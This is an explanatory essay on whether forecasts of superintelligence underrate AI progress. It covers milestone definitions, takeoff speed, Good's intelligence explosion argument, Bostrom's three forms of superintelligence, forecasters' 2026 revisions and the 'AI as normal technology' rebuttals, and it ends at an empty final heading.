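# Do forecasts of superintelligence underrate AI? Timelines, takeoff speed, and the speed, collective and quality forms

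## What is being forecast, and three ways to exceed human intelligence

Superintelligence usually means an AI system, or any other mind, that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers, AI companies and forecasting groups publish estimates of when such a system will exist, how fast AI will improve around that point and when the economy will change as a result. Their estimates differ by decades, and in late 2026 several prominent forecasters moved theirs sharply earlier. That raises the question of whether forecasts have consistently underestimated how fast AI will progress, and whether the next ones will too.

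Forecasts differ partly because people are predicting different events. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task without help, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites both figures in its review of earlier work. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so the two medians are 69 years apart even though they describe nearly the same ability.

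### Four dates

The earliest date in most forecasts is when a particular ability first exists. Even this is ambiguous, because "human-level" can mean as good as a human at any price or as good as a human at a human's price, as the *Superintelligence Reading Group* noted in an online study guide. An AI that did an accountant's work for $10,000 an hour would be a scientific result, but it would not compete with human accountants. Some newer milestones therefore take cost into account. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather give up its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

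A second date marks the automation of AI research, for which the usual milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Besides writing code, a SAR needs research taste, meaning skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. In the 2025 model, its taste must equal that of the company's top researcher. The milestone covers only AI research, so a SAR could still be poor at other work, such as law.

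The third date is for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a concrete test, the AI Futures Project imagines placing the system in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system counts as TED-AI if it could then fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, since there may not be enough computing power to run that many copies.

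Because of that last allowance, the economy needs a fourth date of its own. By this definition, a TED-AI could exist while people still do most office work, with little visible effect on wages or growth. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other events people mean when they talk about timelines, including the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz expects a SAR to lead quickly to a TED-AI, because its owners would use it to build better AI. That may be right, but it is a prediction about the gap between two dates, and a forecaster can expect an early SAR without expecting a TED-AI to follow quickly.

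### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A careful one gives a spread of probabilities, and quoting a single year from it can mislead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That was the group's single most likely year, but many readers took it as the date the group expected. The group's medians were later, because a forecast of this sort has a long tail of late possibilities. Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for automated coding, for example, gives a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085.

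Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level to far beyond it. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set many of the field's terms, called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. In 2025, Lifland called a takeoff fast if AI went from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and gave that a 30% chance. Most takeoffs that forecasters now call fast would be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

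Those durations measure capability, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff by economic growth. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy grows now, so even a slow takeoff by this definition would change the economy drastically.

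The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that the two measures can disagree. Suppose the AI part of the economy quadruples every year, about the rate at which the AI Futures Project saw leading AI companies' revenue growing in late 2025, and the rest of the economy doesn't grow. The first one-year doubling of world output begins when the AI part is half as large as the rest. Over the four years before that, total output rises by only about half. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout, because for most of the period it was too small to noticeably affect the total.

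### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The reason to expect any sudden takeoff at all goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker. The argument, which Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out in a few lines, has three steps:

1. Suppose there is an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
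2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines, which could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first step is stronger than the conclusion requires, because a machine that surpassed people only at designing AI would be enough to start the loop. Forecasters now track the SAR separately from the TED-AI for this reason.

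The argument leaves out how long each round takes. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* covers Bostrom's view that the rate of improvement equals the effort going into it divided by how strongly the system resists improvement. If a new machine doubles the research effort but the next advance takes three times as much work, the rounds get longer and there is no intelligence explosion.

A participant in another session of the same group, *Superintelligence 5*, raised a different objection: Good's reasoning doesn't mention software, so it should also apply to companies and universities. These also outperform any single person and can work on improving organisations, yet none has set off an intelligence explosion. Anyone who accepts the argument for AI has to explain the difference. Possible explanations are that software is easy to copy and easy to edit, unlike a company, but these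 are extra premises that need their own evidence.

### Bostrom's three forms

Good's definition fixes how far the machine must surpass humans and leaves open in what respect. Chapter 3 of Bostrom's book separates three respects.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his passage, in which an emulation at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. That figure is roughly correct, since eight hours times a million is a little over 900 years. The outside world would seem almost frozen to such a mind.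 Even at 10,000 times human speed, a falling teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Familiar analogues are companies, governments and scientific fields. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes Bostrom's account, in which this form is strongest on problems that break into parts that members can work on in parallel and check independently. Adding members or organising them better improves the system.

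Bostrom counts a collective as superintelligent only if it vastly outperforms existing systems, including humanity's own institutions as they were in the early twenty-first century. A data centre running a million AIs, each as able as a good engineer, might fall short. A participant in *Superintelligence 5* reasonably found this threshold odd, because a single mind only has to far outperform individual humans, so "superintelligence" stands for different levels of ability in different kinds of system.

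A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom clarifies this vague definition by comparing the gap between such a mind and humans to the gap between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee could not do algebra even if it had more time. On a smaller scale, a person with perfect eyesight who cannot recognise faces lacks a faculty that effort can only partly replace. People may also lack faculties that other minds could have. The reading group discussed an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a built-in sense for how computer code behaves that is as immediate as human vision.

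Nobody can say how much of the gap between humans and other animals is quality in Bostrom's sense, because humans outdo chimpanzees partly by inheriting what earlier humans learned, which is a collective advantage. Bostrom pointed out that isolated hunter-gatherer bands achieve far more than any animal, even though they have no large society around them. The reply in the reading group was that even an isolated band draws on many generations of knowledge passed down through language.

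One system can have all three advantages. The discussion guide compared them to a baker learning to bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. An AI company that buys faster chips, runs more copies of its model and trains a smarter successor is pursuing all three at once. Bostrom adds that each form could eventually produce the others.

Speed and collective superintelligence still perform differently on particular tasks. A researcher who thinks and reads ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten researchers looking for it in parallel finish only a little sooner than one. The guide suggests that a sufficiently fast mind could do anything a comparable collective does, at least as well, because it doesn't have to split up the work or communicate. Groups may have an advantage because their members have different knowledge and approaches,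 but according to the guide this probably doesn't matter much, since one fast mind could try varied approaches in turn.

### Is quality only speed under another name?

If a fast mind can do the work of a group, perhaps it can also do the work of a smarter mind. The objection in *Superintelligence 5* starts from a result in the theory of computation, that a person with enough paper and patience can follow the steps of any computer program by hand. A human could then in principle compute whatever a quality superintelligence computes, only very slowly, so being smarter would just mean being faster.

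One reply was that people make too many mistakes to carry out a long computation by hand. This is weak, because they could repeat and check each step. A better reply was that following a program is different from finding the right one. A monkey with an immensely fast computer may know exactly what it wants but have no idea how to use the machine to get it. A human with the same computer would do better but would still be limited to the methods they could think of.

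Another participant observed that extra speed shortens every task by the same factor, whereas a better method can make a few tasks easy and leave the others as they were. If one way of searching through *n* items needs *n*² steps and another needs about *n* log *n*, the second is about 100 times quicker for a thousand items and about 50,000 times quicker for a million. The advantage keeps growing with the size of the problem, so no fixed speed-up can match it. Extra speed helps even less on harder problems. If each added element doubles the number of possibilities to try, a mind that thinks a million times faster can handle only about 20 more elements.

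The same participants noted that running an experiment more times reduces its errors, so greater speed can also improve quality somewhat. This blurs the distinction in principle but matters little in practice, because some problems would remain unsolved after any achievable amount of thinking in the same way. The distinction also matters for measurement, because quality is harder to measure than speed. It shows only in problems that people fail to solve however long they take, and forecasters have few of those to extrapolate from.

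### What "systematically underrate" has to mean

A single surprising year is weak evidence that forecasters were too cautious. To test the claim, we have to check whether they consistently underestimated progress across many separate questions, and by more than the uncertainty they stated.

An event that arrives before a forecaster's median date proves almost nothing, since half of all events should do so if the forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% ranges on twenty unrelated questions about AI progress. About two outcomes should land beyond the fast end and about two beyond the slow end. If eight land beyond the fast end, luck is a poor explanation, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see that in fewer than one in two thousand such sets of questions. The questions need to be unrelated because one unexpectedly strong model can break records on ten benchmarks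 in a week, which is closer to one surprise than to ten.

The AI Futures Project's record shows why a single miss is not enough to establish that forecasts underrate AI. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. If METR's central estimate is right, the model underrated AI by more than its stated uncertainty. But METR also said it would not be surprised if overall progress were 1.3 times as fast, in which case the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2-fold.

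The same group has also revised, and perhaps erred, in the other direction. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model had. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update barely changed the group's forecasts, and the November update made them much earlier.

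Revisions like these matter because nobody can yet score a forecast of SAR or TED-AI. Forecasters who use the evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, since any change they can foresee belongs in today's forecast. A long run of revisions toward earlier dates would therefore suggest bias, even before the event. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about November 2026, when he says many people were making updates they should have made months earlier. But a fair count also has to include forecasts whose dates were too early. In an early example, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that tracks such predictions, lists his forecast as a failure.

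## The view that forecasts are too slow

I. J. Good expected superintelligence too early. In 2026, however, several well-known forecasters reported that AI had advanced faster than they predicted, even though most of them had already expected faster progress than their peers did.

### What its holders now expect

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its effects, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Many readers thought he had fallen for the hype of AI company leaders. Todd (2026) concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he had been too cautious. In August 2025 he had forecast that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. He now thinks the company leaders were only a little too optimistic,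 and that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast the time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year, and within two months she raised her forecast. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes 50% of the time. The best model measured by January had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which would give somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, and an 80th percentile of about 40. In February a new model came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100.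 The new estimate was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

By November Cotra was discussing much shorter timelines. METR's study of Anthropic had convinced her that AI was speeding up AI research far more than outsiders had assumed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if this acceleration compounds, a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

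The AI Futures Project made its large revision in the same week. In August, Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had given a SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development, and they put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

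Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He is generally happy with many of his earlier predictions, but he now considers a risk that used to be hypothetical to be severe over the next six to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

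Patel's view changed a great deal in about three months. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

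Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2024 the best models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward. Patel thinks AI research will go the same way because its results are also easy to check. A company can measure whether a new training method works without understanding why. He still considers AI worse than people at almost everything (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*), but he claims that narrow skill at AI research will produce more general systems and bring as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

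### Misreading the trend

Todd attributes his misses mainly to having expected progress to slow down again. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the new trend and the old one.

We can estimate the error from that compromise using the time horizon. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put its doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. These imply growth of about 3.3 times and 6.5 times a year, respectively. A forecaster who takes the geometric mean of the two expects about 4.7 times. If the faster trend continues, the forecast is nearly 30% too low after one year and about half the true value after two.

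Splitting the difference was reasonable, since a short run of fast progress is often partly luck. Forecasters can also correct the mistake once the new trend has lasted long enough. But they face the same doubt whenever progress speeds up again. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), and seven months later the group was surprised again. Splitting the difference will therefore keep producing underestimates only if progress keeps accelerating. If progress slows, forecasters who have learned to trust the newest trend will predict dates that are too early.

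Todd's second mistake was to treat equal percentage-point gains on a benchmark as equal progress. Suppose a model scores 2% one year and 4% the next. A linear forecast adds two points a year, so the score reaches 10% after three more years. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, the score doubles each year and reaches 32% in the same time. Todd says that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

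Scores can't keep doubling, because they stop at 100%. A better measure for the whole range is the odds of a correct answer, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds. Doubling the odds also takes a score of 10% to about 18%, 50% to about 67%, and 90% only to about 95%. A linear extrapolation therefore predicts progress that is much too slow while scores are low and too fast near the top.

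This mistake is easy to fix. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected both it and his expectation of a slowdown, after which his forecasts were more accurate. People who haven't noticed the mistake may keep making it, because every new hard benchmark starts with low scores. It can't explain Cotra's miss, though, since she was already extrapolating a doubling time.

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster has to decide how far the trend must go, and some forecasters set that requirement too high. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. In April, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, which brought his forecast forward independently of any change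 in the trend. Forecasters could keep making this mistake, but a forecaster impressed by a new model can just as easily set the requirement too low.

### What the trend leaves out

Trend lines drawn from earlier years describe a period in which people did nearly all AI research. If AI does a growing share of it, progress will be faster than those lines predict. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace, the milestone is two years away, and if the pace doubles again after the first year, it is 18 months away.

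The AI Futures Project's biggest reason for revising its forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. That doubling means researchers are working much more than twice as fast, because AI assistance doesn't directly supply more chips and researchers use up the easiest ideas first (Linch, 2026, *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*). A forecaster who assumes that researchers' productivity has only doubled will therefore underestimate current AI.

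This is the best reason to expect forecasts to stay too slow, because an extrapolation from past data always misses any later acceleration. Forecasters can include the effect in their models, however, and the AI Futures Project had already done so. Its model underestimated the effect, but a model adjusted to fit one surprising measurement could overestimate it. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson took the study as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back.

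Outsiders also see AI progress late, because they mostly study released models while the companies already work with newer ones. Forecasters could allow for a constant six-month delay if progress were steady, but when the pace doubles, they miss twice as much progress in the same six months. Some of the evidence is never made public. METR's investigators said that most of what they found most informative was in the redacted part of their report.

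Secrecy explains only part of the delay, because the companies had described some of their internal progress in public. Patel notes Anthropic's September report that its Claude models "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Mowshowitz therefore considers the November updates months late. But outsiders had reasons to discount such reports. Lambert (2026) argues in *Where I stand on RSI* that competition and the culture around the San Francisco laboratories amplify every concern about AI. The delay will last as long as companies keep their best models and evidence to themselves, but forecasters can decide how much weight to give to what the companies do report.

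The last proposed mistake is to expect little change once AI matches a human expert, as if a company had only gained one very good employee. A company can run many copies of a trained model day and night. Even at human speed, a thousand copies working nonstop would work as many hours in a year as about 4,400 full-time employees. Christiano's short-term worry is that automation will rapidly increase both the quantity and the quality of the labour going into AI research. Cotra compares the help that Anthropic's researchers may now be getting to a bubble in which ten days pass for every day outside, and she doubts that hiring any number of people would have had the same effect.

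More hours do not guarantee proportionally more output. In March, Cotra considered whether AI managers could divide a long software project among AI workers. She thought this might work surprisingly often but probably not fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. Forecasters can correct the picture of AI as one employee without new data, by thinking about copying and speed. Their slow benchmark forecasts don't show that they hold this picture, because it mostly affects how fast they expect takeoff to be and has little effect on when they expect AI to match an expert.

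### From past error to present error

The simplest argument for a continuing bias is that past forecasts were too slow, so today's probably are too. This works only if whatever made the old forecasts slow still affects the new ones, even after forecasters have tried to correct it.

Two of the revisions support that premise, because the forecasters had already corrected for the acceleration they could see and the corrections were too small. Cotra knew she had underestimated AI before and deliberately set her January median above the long-run trend, but it was out of date by early March. The AI Futures Project had moved its dates earlier twice in 2026 before the November surprise.

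Todd's experience counts against this view, since his forecasts improved once he had found his mistakes. A forecaster who has done that would be correcting the same error twice by moving every date earlier again. Forecasts have also not always been too slow. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that the experts in a 2016 survey placed six AI milestones too early and six too late. Greenblatt had thought very fast progress plausible in 2025, but by August of that year had seen only a moderate speed-up. The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first put actual progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%.

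Forecasts that underestimated AI's test scores are only weak evidence that forecasts of economic change are also too slow. Todd underestimated progress in mathematics and coding, but he was right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and his forecast of AI company revenue for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

The November revisions are less independent than they look. Cotra, Patel and the AI Futures Project all relied on the same METR study. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's essay, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, worked with Patel on much of his essay. The agreement among the revisions is therefore closer to one judgement about one new study than to several independent discoveries of the same bias.

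Mowshowitz thinks the revisions go in the right direction but worries that some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and points out that small differences in acceleration can move the date a long way. Even the November forecasts will be too slow if AI's contribution to research keeps growing faster than forecasters assume. But they rely heavily on the fastest period of progress so far, so they could be too early if a shortage of computing power or good new ideas stops AI's contribution from growing.

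## The view that forecasts are about right or too fast

Most serious critics of the fast forecasts accept that AI is improving quickly, but doubt that automated research will keep accelerating and that the rest of the world will change soon afterwards. A critic can therefore accept that a SAR may arrive in 2027 and still think forecasts of superintelligence are too fast.

### Fast progress with diminishing returns

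The technology writer Ramez Naam expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that even fully automated AI research would probably not lead to runaway improvement, because he estimates that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

Part of the argument is that AI companies have kept up their pace by multiplying the resources they put in, which they can't afford to do forever. Suppose steady progress requires research inputs to triple every year, but companies can only afford to increase them by 50%. AI would then have to double the value of those inputs every year just to keep progress steady, so its help could be large and growing without making progress any faster.

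Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the rest of Naam's case: data from OpenAI show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, and each gain in ability should speed up research by less than the one before. Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Their model suggests that new ideas in AI are getting harder to find.

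Returns could also diminish because AI speeds up some parts of research more than others. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run huge numbers of chips. He thinks experiments will become much easier, but doesn't expect that to make the models dramatically different in nature.

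Growth is also constrained by the time each AI generation takes to produce the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that ability can grow without limit before a finite date only if this time falls rapidly towards zero. If each generation were twice as capable as the last but always took six months to build, ability would quadruple every year, which is steady exponential growth. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date, so an explosion could still be drastic even if the most extreme kind is ruled out.

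The best answer to Naam is that the automated workforce could grow fast enough to outweigh diminishing returns. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concedes that the evidence is preliminary and mixed, and that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. But it calculates that once AI research is fully automated, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce 100-fold. If research output grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, it would still rise tenfold. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, also think automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

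One of Naam's claims already looks wrong. In September he saw no sign that progress was accelerating. Less than two months later, METR published a study that found acceleration at Anthropic, and METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it. Smith points out that the estimate relies on Anthropic's own capability index and on private data, so outsiders have to guess how far to trust it. Still, Garicano and Imas accept that AI progress in general has accelerated.

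A single doubling doesn't refute the argument from diminishing returns, because no explosion would follow if AI's contribution then stopped growing. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, likewise warns that gains over a few generations don't show that the gains will keep compounding. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

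### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor set out a broader alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that will soon outgrow human control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor caution readers who came round to this view because GPT-5 disappointed them, since the view doesn't depend on AI progress stalling.

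In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how far it had automated its work, and some people took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching. Narayanan responded with a note distinguishing six things that are easy to confuse: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

None of these guarantees the next. A researcher can delegate an experiment to AI and still have to check the result. AI might do every task without help while people decide which tasks are worth doing. A fully automated laboratory could produce more papers without producing more knowledge, and even if knowledge grew faster, each new improvement might be harder to find than the last. Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would still do the essential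 but hard-to-formalise work between those tasks, so their speed would limit the whole process.

His evidence comes from software engineering. In 2025 many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would grow enormously and engineers would become obsolete. Many teams have since more or less reached that level of AI use. They ship software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off, and companies still need engineers.

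*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, from AI as Normal Technology, explains this by dividing the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. AI has mostly sped up the building. In a study of 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

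That result is less surprising given that coding is only part of a developer's work. Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on it. If coding became instantaneous and nothing else changed, a developer at the low end would get about 1.1 times as much done, and one at the high end about 2.6 times. We would expect a 30% gain if coding had been a little under a quarter of the work.

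AI research may not follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, the same multiple as the GitHub figure. METR's central estimate implies a 1.7-fold speed-up, much larger than the 30% gain in the software precedent, but the 1.2-fold speed-up at the low end is close to it. The comparison is rough because releases and capability gains are different units. On this comparison, the precedent and METR's study conflict only if METR's central estimate is about right.

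The precedent may fit AI research poorly, because commercial engineers spend much of their time learning what customers want and making sure the product won't fail them. A researcher running an experiment inside an AI company has no customer for it and can throw away code that doesn't work.

Narayanan's deeper worry is what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse, because researchers who all consult similar models will tend to have similar ideas. A laboratory can also spend years optimising the wrong thing, because productivity is visible immediately but progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

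In November, Patel answered a similar objection from Cindy Wu, a critic of his essay. She had argued that the hard part of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Others could include how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematics problems it solves. He added that improvements found using narrow measures have helped with many other tasks before. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation and later turned out to be good at generating text and images.

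Patel also commissioned a comparison of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. The main gains in the public datasets came from better filtering and from AI-generated text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without other expertise. The result therefore supports Wu less than it would if good data needed experts from every field. Patel's examples make it likely that automated researchers would have useful targets for a while, but they don't show that years of intense optimisation for those targets would keep raising general ability.

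The events of 2026 complicate Narayanan's chain. He noted that the highest level of automation in Anthropic's chart was still at 0%, yet METR's central estimate implies a large acceleration. Progress can apparently speed up a good deal while people are still running the process, so forecasters who expect acceleration only after full automation will predict it too late.

Nobody has demonstrated full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic said in June that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously. In his July keynote, he defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement makes the future unlike the past. But he doesn't think it would necessarily produce superintelligence, because he believes the real bottlenecks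 are external.

### Limits outside the laboratory

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor gave several reasons to expect slow progress outside AI companies, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied to each.

The essay argued that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. For instance, a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project responded that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system.

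Both sides can be right about the facts, because many people can use a technology without relying on it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The share of working hours matters more for the economy, but it matters little for when a SAR arrives. That depends on adoption inside AI companies, which face little regulation and already use their newest models.

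The essay's other main argument was that AI has to learn some things from real-world experience, which it cannot speed up. The program AlphaZero mastered board games in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could not safely let cars that drove badly practice on public roads. The AI Futures Project replied that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because AI needs far more examples than people do, and researchers can reduce that need.

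This reply works well for driving but less well for knowledge that depends on waiting for results. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, however clever its designer is. A better researcher might need fewer trials by choosing more promising drugs, or might find an early sign that predicts survival and measure that instead. AI research has few waits that long, so this limit affects medicine and economic policy more than it affects takeoff inside a company.

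### Doubts about superintelligence itself

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that "superintelligence" has a definite meaning, and forecasts of it make sense only if it does. They argue that intelligence is not well defined, especially across species, and can't be measured on a single scale. They would rather discuss power, the ability to change one's environment, which people have greatly increased with technology.

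The AI Futures Project replied by citing a joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues (2017) that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define in odd cases, such as a very long, thin snake, but everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Similarly, we may be unable to say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but both were clearly smarter than a tree shrew.

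That seems right for very large gaps, but many forecasts don't need the general concept. The test for TED-AI, for instance, is based on the share of remote-work jobs a system could automate, which doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. The objection is stronger against claims that a later system will be some number of times smarter than humans.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggested that AI may have little room to exceed human ability. AI far outperforms people at chess, but they thought few real-world cognitive tasks were like chess. In many others, they argued, chance sets a limit on performance that people have nearly reached. Their examples were forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

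The Brier score, a common accuracy measure, illustrates this. It is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A human who says 60% has an average error of 0.22, so the perfect forecaster's error is less than 5% lower.

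But the 70% depends on what information a forecaster has and can use, and someone who understood the situation better might reasonably say 95%. The AI Futures Project argues that experts in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get, but superforecasters later beat them, and better ways of combining many people's forecasts raised the standard again. The project agrees that forecasting may be closer to its ceiling than most fields are, but sees no reason for that ceiling to be at the human level.

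Mathematics has since become a strong counterexample to the claim that few important tasks are like chess. OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, and a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude then solved another by proving the Riemann hypothesis. These results do not affect the two named predictions, because a proof, unlike an election, can be checked and involves no chance.

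### Right direction, disputed speed

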